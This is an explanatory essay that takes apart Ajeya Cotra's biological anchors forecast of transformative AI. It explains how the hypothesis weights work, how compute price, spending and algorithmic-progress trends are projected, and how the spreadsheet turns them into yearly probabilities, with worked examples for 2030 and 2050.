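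David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, objected to mixing the distributions at all. According to the summary of his review in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he treated all the frameworks as measurements of the same quantity. The standard way to combine several uncertain measurements of one value is to multiply their distributions point by point and rescale the result. Two bell curves with medians of 1e28 and 1e38 and equal widths would combine into a narrower curve around 1e33. Roodman recognised that this looks strange, and he wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way of reconciling the frameworks rather than apply the calculation mechanically.

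Commenters on the post reply that multiplication would be right if the hypotheses were separate pieces of evidence about one number. Cotra's hypotheses are rival accounts of which route to a transformative model is cheapest. At most one can be correct, so combining the short-horizon and long-horizon accounts shouldn't make a value between their estimates more likely. The reply seems correct about the arithmetic.

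This does not undermine Roodman's broader suggestion of a single framework with two levels of training. The inner level trains one network, as a lifetime of experience trains one brain. The outer level searches for better designs, as evolution did and as AI researchers do. The lifetime and evolution figures would then describe two parts of one process, whereas the mixture treats them as alternatives and divides probability between them.

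### What a weight means when several hypotheses could work

Cotra's 10% for evolution is the probability that the smallest sufficient amount of compute is in the range that the evolution hypothesis describes. She puts the probability that an evolution-sized run would succeed at about 90%, which is higher because it includes cases where less compute would also be enough. For example, if 1e31 FLOP were enough for a short-horizon run, a run with 1e41 FLOP would presumably work as well.

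Someone who wants to enter different weights should therefore start from the running total. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that short-horizon training would work, a 60% chance that medium-horizon or cheaper training would, and an 85% chance that long-horizon or cheaper training would. The weights are the initial 30% and the next two increases, 30% and 25%, with 15% left over. Entering 30%, 60% and 85% as the weights would give a total of 175%.

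Another commenter on Roodman's review suggests that when any one of several routes would be enough, the model should draw a requirement for every route and keep the minimum. Suppose two independent routes each have a requirement that is log-uniform between 1e30 and 1e40 FLOP. A half-and-half mixture gives a 50% chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough. Taking the minimum raises that chance to 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), because 1e35 FLOP fails only if it is too little for both routes.

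Cotra defines the weights so that they already refer to the route that needs the least compute, so taking the minimum as well would make the forecast too early. The minimum would be the right method if each distribution described how much compute one route needs, whether or not another route needs less. Her definition relies heavily on judgement, though, because the forecaster has to estimate mentally how likely it is that every route needing less compute fails, including routes that might fail for the same reason.

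Each hypothesis also represents a range of training compute more than a particular method. Cotra counts a hypothesis as correct if any training run succeeds using an amount of compute well inside its distribution, even if the run looks nothing like her description. Because the distributions overlap, a success at 1e34 FLOP could count for either the genome or the medium-horizon hypothesis. Moving weight between those two makes little difference because their medians are only one order of magnitude apart, whereas moving weight from the medium-horizon to the long-horizon hypothesis shifts that weight by about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

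Some forecasters also use the weights to account for things the model leaves out. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives personal weights that allow for wars, pandemics and economic disruption, which would delay transformative AI without changing how much compute it takes to train. The post advises readers to ignore those weights and look only at the final distribution.

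## Projecting compute prices, spending and algorithmic progress

Cotra turns the 2020 training requirement into dates by projecting three trends from 2025 to 2100: the price of compute, spending on the largest training run, and algorithmic progress. With her central inputs, the compute budget grows from 4e26 FLOP in 2025 to about 2e32 FLOP in 2050. Cotra calls these inputs much more tentative than her distributions for the 2020 requirement and encourages readers to replace them with their own.

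### Steady change that levels off

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extending such a line far enough gives absurd results. If spending on the largest training run started at $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years, it would exceed the entire output of the United States by about 2057.

Each trend therefore needs a limit. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of the role of hardware in AI forecasts, explains that Cotra models all three trends as logistic curves on a logarithmic scale. The quantity changes at a nearly constant exponential rate at first, slows down as it approaches the limit, and ends up almost flat. The user chooses a starting value, an initial doubling or halving time, and the limit. One formula with this shape is:

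log X = log S + G × [2 / (1 + e^(−2rt/G)) − 1]

X is the value t years after the start, S is the starting value, and the logarithms are to base 10. G is the distance from S to the limit in orders of magnitude (OOM), and r is the initial rate in OOM per year, which equals 0.301 divided by the doubling time in years. The bracketed expression rises from 0 towards 1, so X rises from S towards the limit. For a quantity that falls, such as the compute requirement, the second term is subtracted.

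In Cotra's price forecast, compute per dollar starts at 4e17 FLOP, initially doubles every 2.5 years and has a limit of 1e24 FLOP. The gap between the starting value and the limit, G, is therefore 6.4 orders of magnitude (OOM), and the initial growth rate, r, is 0.12 OOM per year. After 25 years, the formula adds 2.8 OOM, compared with 3.0 under steady doubling, so the limit has little effect before 2050. After 75 years, the formula adds 5.7 OOM, while steady doubling would add 9.0 and overshoot the limit.

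Cotra recognises that a hard maximum is a simplification, since progress would more likely slow than stop. The simplification makes the model's projections for the later decades of the century somewhat too pessimistic.

### The price of compute in 2025

Cotra's starting price comes from the cost of renting a V100, the Nvidia chip that was the most advanced on the public market when she wrote the report. The calculation is:

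FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds per hour / rental price per hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Cotra assumes a utilisation of about one third, which was typical at the time. A V100 performs about 1e14 FLOP/s at its peak and cost about $1 an hour to rent. That gives 1e14 × 1/3 × 3,600, or 1.2e17 FLOP per dollar, close to the 1e17 that she uses for 2020. Two doublings bring her 2020 figure to 4e17 in 2025.

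The 4e17 figure already includes the one-third utilisation, so multiplying it by a third again would make every later budget three times too small. But someone who starts from a chip's advertised speed does have to reduce it.

Cotra later found that the model's assumptions about rental price, chip and utilisation had made compute look too expensive. Large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, the A100 chip released in late 2020 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar, and utilisation rose to about 50%. Together, these corrections raise the starting value for computation per dollar roughly tenfold.

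### How fast the price falls

Cotra assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years from 2025. This rate is a compromise between two historical trends. Until the mid-2000s, progress fairly closely followed Moore's law, in the loose sense of computing power doubling every one to two years. From 2008 to 2018, effective FLOP per dollar doubled only every three to four years.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her reasons for choosing a rate between the slower recent trend and the faster older one. She thinks the recent trend is probably more informative and may reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend lasted much longer and continued through more than one change in the type of hardware, so she doesn't want to extrapolate ten slow years over a much longer period. A technical advisor also told her that the A100 improved on the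 V100 by enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

The data available in 2020 mostly showed slower progress than Cotra assumes. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the cheapest hardware was becoming ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years over the preceding 25 years. For the graphics chips used in machine learning, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* found that the price of computing fell 17% a year, or tenfold in about 12.5 years. Cotra's assumed rate gives a tenfold fall in 8.3 years. The table converts these figures to doubling times.

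| Trend | Time for a tenfold gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Older trend, about 25 years | 4 years | 1.2 years |
| Cotra's forecast | 8.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Graphics chips, late 2007 to 2019 | 12.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Cheapest hardware, recent trend | 10 to 16 years | 3.0 to 4.8 years |

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that a single new chip is weak evidence and that the length of the older trend is not much stronger evidence. It forecasts that compute prices will keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits, and gives about a 20% chance that progress will speed up robustly over the next 20 years and stay fast for another 30. If prices halve every 3.5 years, a dollar in 2050 would buy about a seventh of the compute Cotra projects.

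A commenter on that post replies that the forecast needs the price of computation for large AI training runs, which can fall faster than the price of computation in general. Chips designed for AI can leave out features that other programs need, use less precise numbers and exchange data faster. *Transformative AI and Compute* makes a similar argument about Moore's law, which originally described only the number of transistors on a chip. The switch from general-purpose processors to graphics chips improved AI training far more than expected from the growth in transistor numbers.

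Cotra also estimated the gains one by one. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises how she thinks FLOP per dollar could grow about 144-fold in 20 years:

- More efficient transistors contribute a factor of 3.
- Chip designs specialised for deep learning contribute a factor of 6. About half of this gain comes from moving data shorter distances, since communication accounts for roughly 70% to 80% of a graphics chip's cost. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers contributes the remaining factor of 2.
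- Slower improvement lets manufacturers spread their research costs over more years of sales, which contributes a factor of 2.
- Buyers can likewise keep each chip for longer before it becomes obsolete, for another factor of 2.
- Economies of scale, greater specialisation and more intense optimisation contribute a final factor of 2.

Some of these gains depend on progress in chips slowing down. If designs stop changing every two years, chips become cheaper to make and last longer, so the price of a FLOP can keep falling after chips stop getting much faster.

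A 144-fold gain in 20 years means doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than Cotra's 2.5. Her estimate for the next two decades therefore has reasonable support, even though the recent trend was slower. Her figure also falls between the two doubling times that Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* later measured, 2.07 years for chips commonly used in machine learning research and 2.95 years for the top chips at any given time.

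### The limit on price improvements

The price projection has much weaker support after 2040. Multiplying the 2020 value of 1e17 FLOP per dollar by 144 gives 1.4e19 around 2040. The limit in the spreadsheet is 1e24, almost 70,000 times higher. The itemised gains cover only the improvements to silicon chips that Cotra could foresee. To reach 1e24, she relies on improvements nobody has thought of yet and on new kinds of hardware. She thinks the most likely new hardware is optical computing, which uses light instead of electric currents, and that three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing are further away.

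The total gain after 2025 is a little over six orders of magnitude. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, this is about half the number of orders of magnitude that computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s. The projection is cautious as an extrapolation of the whole history of computing, but optimistic if the slowdown after 2008 reflects physical limits.

Another commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, who works in a related industry, points out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, whereas the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080. Steady doubling at Cotra's rate would reach 1e24 FLOP per dollar in about 2078, so the two problems would arise at around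 the same time. The commenter acknowledges that newer factories also produce more, but argues that this doesn't solve the problem because nobody can build a fraction of a factory.

Cotra says that her compute price forecast feels solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" afterwards, and that it is the estimate most likely to be knowably mistaken. Semiconductor industry experts regularly publish detailed forecasts, but she had not read them or interviewed a hardware expert.

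### Why spending gets separate treatment before 2025

Training AlphaStar cost about $1 million. Cotra thought companies had already trained unpublished models for two to eight times as much, and she expected the largest run to cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. She expected the cost to reach $1 billion by 2025.

Spending that grows from $1 million to $1 billion in five years doubles every six months. Cotra considered this consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies such as Google. She thought excitement about deep learning was enough for several companies to pay for training runs costing a few hundred million dollars, even if the runs produced only promising research results. For more expensive runs, a company would need stronger evidence that it could make the money back.

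Such growth can't last long. If spending had kept doubling every six months after 2025, it would have reached 1% of US GDP by about 2029. Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018) estimated that rapidly growing spending would reach the scale of a national megaproject within 3.5 to 10 years. But applying a slower rate from 2020 onwards would also have been wrong, because a two-year doubling time would have taken spending from $1 million to less than $6 million by 2025.

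Cotra therefore treats 2020 to 2025 as a rapid catch-up from small research budgets to what companies could already afford, and starts her long-run curves in 2025. As a result, all later spending in her projection depends on one guess about 2025. If the largest training run that year cost $300 million, her conservative value, spending would stay at about a third of her central path until it neared the limit. In 2022, after a fall in technology stocks, she thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was somewhat less likely than before.

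### How fast spending grows after 2025

For the years after 2025, Cotra works backwards from what a company could pay in 2040 if it had a chance to train a transformative model. Her reasoning, which Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out with page references, has five steps:

1. Large technology companies had $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash in 2019.
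2. Their market value was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion.
3. A company could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion.
4. These companies would grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving, so one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project by 2040.
5. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run. That leaves about $100 billion for the final run.

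Step 5 distinguishes the whole project from its final training run. In 2020, projects cost 10 to 100 times as much as their final runs. Cotra expects this ratio to fall because a company that pays billions for a training run has a strong incentive to put as much of its money as possible into that run.

If spending grows from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, its doubling time is 2.26 years. Cotra's report rounds this to "about two years", and the template spreadsheet also uses 2. But Hadshar lists 2.5 as the value in Cotra's model, and Cotra reviewed that comparison before publication. Steady growth from $1 billion in 2025 would reach $181 billion in 2040 with a doubling time of 2 years, or $64 billion with 2.5 years.

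The spreadsheet uses the doubling time at the start of the period, and growth then slows as spending approaches its limit. A starting doubling time of 2 years therefore gives less than $181 billion in 2040. If spending as a share of GDP follows the levelling-off formula above, 2 years gives about $73 billion and 2.5 years gives $40 billion. The calculations below use 2 years because the result is closer to Cotra's target of $100 billion.

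Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting competition, expected spending to grow much more slowly. Hadshar infers from the median answers of its superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and that spending would then double only every 8.4 years. Many of them started from current costs and multiplied by a modest factor, whereas Cotra asked what companies could afford. Some also argued that a shortage of text would keep models small, or that better algorithms and cheaper chips would offset the demand for larger runs.

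Cotra's method seems better suited to a period when companies spend far less than they could, because current costs are then a poor guide to the limit. Early evidence favoured it too, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the superforecasters' median for 2024. But her method assumes that companies know what they stand to gain. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar argues that a clear incentive to build a transformative model is an upper bound rather than a typical case, and she would lengthen the doubling time to 3 years.

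### The limit of 1% of GDP

Cotra limits spending on a single training run to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She derives this limit from two American projects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, an average of 0.34% per year. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four peak years, an average of 0.9% per year.

Transformative AI would probably be worth more than either project, economically and strategically, so she raises the figure to 1% of GDP per year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, the run costs 1% of one year's GDP.

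The 1% limit covers only the computation for the final run. If that run took a fifth of the project's money, the whole project would be larger relative to the economy than Apollo, which reached 3.6%. The same reasoning would give a limit of 2.5% if the final run took half the money, or 0.5% if it took a tenth.

Hadshar regards the megaproject comparison as another upper bound, because governments might not get involved and a company could spend 1% of GDP on one training run only if wealth became very concentrated. This is a reasonable objection to using the limit as a central estimate, but lowering the limit has a small effect on the forecast. Halving it would eventually halve the budget, a reduction of 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the distribution for the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

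A government could also approach the limit much earlier than Cotra's path does. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* finds that a US government project could complete a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it spent a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan or Apollo projects at their peak. Cotra's inputs give a budget of about 1.4e27 FLOP for 2027, less than a hundredth as much.

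Cotra assumes that the largest economy grows by 3% a year, close to the American average over the previous few decades. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so it would be about $24 trillion in 2025 and $51 trillion in 2050, in 2020 dollars. The spending limit for a training run rises with GDP, from about $240 billion in 2025 to $510 billion in 2050. If the limit stayed at its 2025 level, the 2050 budget would be less than half as large.

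### The budget for each year

The budget for 2040 shows how the inputs combine:

1. The 15 years from 2025 contain six price halvings, so FLOP per dollar is 4e17 × 2^6, or 2.6e19.
2. They contain 7.5 doublings of spending, which gives $1 billion × 2^7.5, or $181 billion.
3. The limit is 1% of $38 trillion, or $380 billion, so it doesn't yet apply.
4. The budget is 2.6e19 × 1.81e11, or about 5e30 FLOP.

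The table gives the results for other years. In the fourth column, prices and spending change steadily until spending reaches the GDP limit. The last column applies the levelling-off formula to price and to spending as a share of GDP.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Cost of largest run | Budget with steady change | Budget with gradual levelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4e17 | $1 billion | 4e26 FLOP | 4e26 FLOP |
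| 2030 | 1.6e18 | $5.7 billion | 9e27 FLOP | 9e27 FLOP |
| 2040 | 2.6e19 | $181 billion | 5e30 FLOP | 2e30 FLOP |
| 2050 | 4.1e20 | $510 billion | 2e32 FLOP | 7e31 FLOP |

With steady change, spending reaches the GDP limit in about 2042. The budget grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year until then and about 1.4 a year afterwards, when almost all the growth comes from cheaper compute because spending can grow only as fast as the economy. Gradual levelling spreads this slowdown over a longer period and makes the budgets for 2040 and 2050 about a third as large as in the steady calculation. The steady calculation is good enough for a quick check, but it overstates the budget from the mid-2030s onwards.

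If spending doubled every 2.5 years, it would not reach its limit until about 2047, and the 2040 budget would fall to 1.6e30 FLOP under steady change. The 2050 budget would be unchanged because spending would be at the limit in both cases. The disagreement over the doubling time therefore matters most for forecasts around 2040.

If prices and spending change steadily, the compute budget grows by 5.7 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2050, with 3.0 from cheaper compute and 2.7 from higher spending. After 2050, the model depends mainly on compute prices, and Cotra trusts the price forecast least for that period.

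### Evidence on algorithmic progress

Cotra's main source for the rate of algorithmic progress is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much training compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, on a standard set of photographs called ImageNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months.

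The study also reports an example from outside AI, in which commercial programs running on fixed hardware halved the time they needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra knew of one other systematic attempt to measure such trends, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), but didn't examine it in detail because it largely predates the deep learning boom and mostly covers other kinds of software. Paul Christiano, who knew the results, told her they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

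Cotra chose slower rates, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, for two reasons. First, the measured tasks were narrow and had clear scores, so large groups of researchers could work directly on reducing the compute they required. Nobody has trained a model on a transformative task, so improvements there have to come indirectly, for example when a better design for image classifiers also helps a transformative model. Second, a transformative model may need several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and control of movement. If researchers greatly reduced the compute needed to train one ability but not the others, the total might fall only slightly.

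Taking 14 months as the low end of Cotra's evidence, Hadshar estimates that this adjustment multiplies the halving time by about 1.7, to 24 months. Cotra gives no formula for the adjustment and says there is "massive room for judgment" about its size and even its direction.

In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar also reports an argument for adjusting in the opposite direction, from Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the comparison with the XPT. A benchmark from 2012 measures how little compute a new algorithm needs to do something an old one could already do, but it misses improvements that make entirely new abilities possible. Hadshar guessed that this effect was smaller than the one Cotra described, but thought it justified a somewhat faster rate.

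Astral Codex Ten adds that the speed of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task like matching AlexNet, but harder tasks, such as improving frontier models, left more room for progress. Cotra's argument about narrow benchmarks was plausible in 2020, but she had no measurement of the effect's size, and she had much less evidence for slowing the rate than for the rate itself. Of the model's four main components, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

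### Different rates and limits for each hypothesis

Cotra gives each hypothesis its own halving time and its own limit on total improvement. The higher the 2020 compute requirement a hypothesis implies, the less efficient 2020 algorithms must be, and the more room researchers have to improve them.

The table shows her values. The last column applies the levelling-off formula from 2025.

| Hypothesis | Halving time | Limit | Median in 2020 | Median in 2100 | Reduction by 2050 |
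|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 1e28 | 1e26 | 1.6 OOM |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOM | 1e31 | 3e29 | 1.7 OOM |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3e33 | 3e30 | 2.1 OOM |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOM | 3e34 | 3e31 | 2.5 OOM |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOM | 1e38 | 1e34 | 2.9 OOM |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOM | 1e41 | 1e36 | 3.2 OOM |

*Transformative AI and Compute* gives Cotra's ranges as 2 to 3 years and 1 to 5 orders of magnitude (OOM), but her individual values run from 2 to 3.5 years and from 2 to 5 OOM. The short-horizon medians in her text also differ by only 1.5 OOM, although the limit is 2 OOM. This is further evidence that she rounded the 2020 median down from about 3e31.

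The lifetime hypothesis shows why a single limit for all six hypotheses would cause problems. With a limit of 2 OOM, the requirement falls to 1e26 FLOP, still 100 times the 1e24 that a human brain performs by the age of 32. With the 5 OOM that Cotra allows for evolution, it would fall to 1e23, a tenth of the brain's computation. This is possible, but it would contradict the idea behind the hypothesis.

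At a constant halving time of 2 years, the medium-horizon requirement would reach its limit of 3 OOM by 2045, and even the evolution hypothesis would reach its limit of 5 OOM by 2058, so algorithmic progress contributes little to the forecast in the second half of the century. Cotra's evidence for the limits is weaker than her evidence for the rates, because a study of seven years of progress can't show where progress will stop.

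The model also treats algorithmic progress and hardware progress as independent. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* suggests that a forecaster who expects slower hardware progress should be more conservative about algorithmic progress too. Expensive compute gives researchers a stronger reason to look for efficient methods, but it also limits how many experiments they can run. If the second effect is stronger, slow hardware progress would delay transformative AI both by limiting how much compute a given budget buys and by slowing the fall in the amount of compute that training requires.

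### Breakthroughs and the starting year

The halving times describe only gradual improvement. Cotra also considers breakthroughs, which could make a transformative model feasible even if the requirement with 2020 methods is astronomically large. The spreadsheet can account for them through separate 2025 and 2100 values for the probability that the requirement exceeds all six hypotheses. One filled-in copy lowers this probability from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100. The spreadsheet has no separate input for a breakthrough that greatly reduced the compute needed for training under one of the six hypotheses.

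Cotra's distributions are based on 2020 algorithms, but the spreadsheet's curves start in 2025. A separate row adjusts each hypothesis's starting requirement for algorithmic progress in those five years. The template sets this row to zero, which leaves out that progress. With a halving time of 2 years, the requirement would fall by 0.75 OOM between 2020 and 2025, so someone rebuilding the calculation would enter −0.75. With the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured, the entry would be about −1.1.

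## Calculating the probability for each year

The template spreadsheet combines the notebook's six distributions with the yearly compute budgets. For each year from 2025 to 2100, it calculates the probability that a developer could afford to train a transformative model. With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### The rule

The calculation for one year has five steps:

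1. Take one hypothesis's distribution for the 2020 training requirement.
2. Divide every value in it by the algorithmic gain up to that year. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole distribution to the left without changing its shape.
3. Find the share of the distribution that lies at or below the year's budget.
4. Multiply that share by the hypothesis's weight.
5. Repeat this for the other five hypotheses and add up the six results.

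As a formula:

Pr(Y) = Σ wᵢ × Cᵢ(B(Y) × gᵢ(Y))

- Pr(Y) is the probability that the training run is affordable by year Y.
- i stands for one of the six hypotheses, and Σ means adding up the results for all six.
- wᵢ is the weight of hypothesis i. The six weights add up to 90%.
- B(Y) is the compute budget in year Y, in FLOP.
- gᵢ(Y) is the algorithmic gain for hypothesis i, the factor by which better algorithms have reduced its requirement.
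- Cᵢ(x) is the share of hypothesis i's 2020 distribution at or below x FLOP.

The steps divide the requirement by the gain. The formula instead multiplies the budget by the gain, which gives the same result and expresses the budget in 2020 terms.

In the model, budgets only grow and requirements only fall, so a training run that is affordable in one year stays affordable. Pr(Y) is therefore cumulative, and the probability that a run first becomes affordable between two years is the later year's Pr(Y) minus the earlier year's. Between 2030 and 2050, for example, it is 47% − 8%, or 39%.

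### Filling in the template

The template holds the imported distributions in one tab and has cells for all the other inputs. The inputs for prices, spending and GDP apply to every hypothesis, while each hypothesis has its own cells for weight, algorithmic progress and starting requirement.

The weights in the template are conditional on at least one hypothesis being true. They don't need to add up to 1, because the spreadsheet rescales them. The weight in the formula is therefore:

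wᵢ = (1 − N) × cᵢ

N is the probability that none of the hypotheses is enough, and cᵢ is the rescaled weight of hypothesis i. N has separate cells for 2025 and 2100. The short-horizon hypothesis has 20 of the 90 percentage points, so its cᵢ is 22.2%. When N is 10%, its wᵢ is 90% of 22.2%, which is the original 20%.

The blank template doesn't contain Cotra's forecast. It weights all six hypotheses equally, sets N to zero, and limits algorithmic improvement to zero orders of magnitude, which switches off algorithmic progress even though the halving times are set to two years. Someone who changes only the price of compute will therefore get a result that doesn't reflect her assumptions.

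### 2050 in full

The 2050 budget is about 2e32 FLOP if prices and spending change steadily up to their limits. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, algorithms reduce the requirement by just over 2.5 OOM by then, or about 350-fold. In 2020 terms, the budget is worth:

2e32 × 350 = 7e34 FLOP

This compute budget is about twice the medium-horizon median of 3e34, so it covers slightly more than half of that distribution. It is thousands of times the short-horizon median of 1e31, but less than a thousandth of the long-horizon median of 1e38.

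The notebook calculates the exact shares from its samples. A hand calculation can approximate them by replacing each distribution with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the published median. Reasonable standard deviations are 4 OOM for the three neural network hypotheses, 3 for the genome hypothesis, and 5 for the lifetime and evolution hypotheses. The 4 OOM comes mostly from uncertainty about F, the model's FLOP per subjective second, which contributes about 3.6 OOM. The rest comes from uncertainty about the amount of data and the horizon length.

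For the medium-horizon hypothesis, 7e34 is about 0.4 OOM (0.1 standard deviations) above the median, and 54% of a bell curve lies below that point. The table gives the same calculation for all six hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Gain by 2050 | Budget in 2020 terms | 2020 median | Share covered | Weight | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 40 | 8e33 | 1e28 | 88% | 5% | 4.4 |
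| Short horizon | 50 | 1e34 | 1e31 | 77% | 20% | 15.5 |
| Genome | 110 | 2e34 | 3e33 | 62% | 10% | 6.2 |
| Medium horizon | 350 | 7e34 | 3e34 | 54% | 30% | 16.2 |
| Long horizon | 900 | 2e35 | 1e38 | 25% | 15% | 3.7 |
| Evolution | 1,500 | 3e35 | 1e41 | 14% | 10% | 1.4 |
| None is enough | | | | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 100% | 47 |

The total is consistent with the published results, which Epoch AI gives as about 47% and Hadshar as about 46%. The short-horizon and medium-horizon hypotheses account for two thirds of the total.

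The agreement doesn't depend on the exact widths of the curves. Reducing the standard deviation for the neural network hypotheses from 4 OOM to 3 raises the total by less than one percentage point, because it puts more of the short-horizon distribution within the budget and less of the long-horizon one. The budget also matters less than one might expect. If prices and spending level off gradually, the 2050 budget is only about 7e31 FLOP, a third of what it would otherwise be, and the total falls to 44%.

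Around 2050, each additional order of magnitude in the budget adds 7 or 8 percentage points to the probability. The published probability rises by about 1.5 points a year then, so an error of one order of magnitude in the budget or the requirement moves the median date by roughly five years.

### 2030 more briefly

The 2030 budget is about 9e27 FLOP, and five years of algorithmic progress multiply it by only 3 to 6, depending on the hypothesis. That makes it equivalent to about 3e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms under the short-horizon hypothesis and 5e28 under the medium-horizon one. Both values are far below the median training requirements for those hypotheses.

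For 2030, the same bell curves give a total of about 11%, above the published 8%. Their total is too high because they leave out Cotra's correction for compute that was already affordable in 2020. Much of what the 2030 budget covers is below 1e27 FLOP, where the correction applies. Applying it to the bell curves lowers the total to about 9%. For 2050, the correction changes the total by less than one percentage point because the budget by then extends far beyond the corrected range.

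The early probabilities also depend on how wide the distributions are. A budget almost 6 OOM below the medium-horizon median has a 7% chance of being enough if that distribution has a standard deviation of 4 OOM, but only a 3% chance if the standard deviation is 3 OOM. Cotra told Filan that she trusted the median more than any other output, although Open Philanthropy was more interested in the chance of an early date.

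### The published outputs

The best-guess copy of the spreadsheet gives these results:

| Year | Probability that the training run is affordable |
|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% |
| 2031 | 10% |
| 2050 | 46% to 47% |
| 2052 | 50% |
| 2100 | about 78% |

The probability doesn't reach 90% before 2100.

Other accounts give slightly different figures. Karnofsky rounds the results to more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critical review of his forecasts, lists Cotra's best guesses as 18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100. A commenter on the review takes the median from her spreadsheet to be 2053, not 2052. These differences don't matter, because each year near the median adds only about 1.5 percentage points to the probability.

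According to the Alignment Newsletter, the median is near 2040 in Cotra's aggressive version and near 2080 in her conservative one. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* quotes 2090 for the conservative median, perhaps from a different draft. It also quotes the probabilities she considers defensible, which range from 2% to 45% for 2036 and from 60% to 90% for 2100. The highest probability is more than 20 times the lowest for 2036, but only 1.5 times the lowest for 2100.

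Cotra calls the aggressive and conservative medians the most aggressive and most conservative plausible ones. She attaches no probability to the range between them, so it isn't a confidence interval, as the same commenter points out. Averaging the two to get a better central estimate would be a mistake, because she didn't choose them to be equally far from her best guess.

### How much the weights and trends matter

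Before settling on her weights, Cotra tried weighting all the hypotheses equally. She told Filan that this gave about the same chance of an affordable training run within 30 years, but quite different chances within five and ten years. Using only the three neural network hypotheses, weighted equally, also gave similar results.

The bell curves show the same pattern. Giving each of the six hypotheses a weight of 15% makes the total for 2050 48%, one point higher than with Cotra's weights. The lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses raise the total about as much as the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses lower it. For 2030, equal weights raise the probability from about 9% to 11%, a proportionally larger change, mainly because they triple the weight of the lifetime hypothesis.

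Astral Codex Ten goes further and says the estimates barely change if one keeps only the medium-horizon hypothesis. That holds for 2050, when giving it the full 90% produces a total of about 48%, but not for 2030, when the total would fall to about 6%. The choice of weights therefore has little effect on the median but matters for forecasts of the next decade.

Large changes in the trends have a stronger effect. Hadshar replaced several of Cotra's inputs with the median forecasts of the XPT superforecasters, who expected much lower spending and slower price falls, but faster algorithmic progress. The 2050 budget is then only about 1.3e28 FLOP, 16,000 times smaller than with Cotra's inputs. This lowers the probability for 2050 to about 20% and for 2100 to about 60%. Cutting the budget by more than 4 OOM reduces the 2050 probability by only a little over half because the requirement is spread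 over so many OOM.

Cotra's model produces these percentages from the superforecasters' inputs. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave their own forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, which were later than the model's.

### Why the curve flattens

The published probability rises by about 2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, but by only 0.6 points a year between 2050 and 2100, mainly because the trends have limits. The table shows how fast the budget grows in 2020 terms under the medium-horizon hypothesis if each trend continues steadily until it reaches its limit.

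| Period | What is still improving | OOM per year | Years to gain one OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2042 | Spending, prices and algorithms | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2042 to 2045 | Prices, algorithms and GDP | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| 2045 to 2078 | Prices and GDP | 0.13 | 7.5 |
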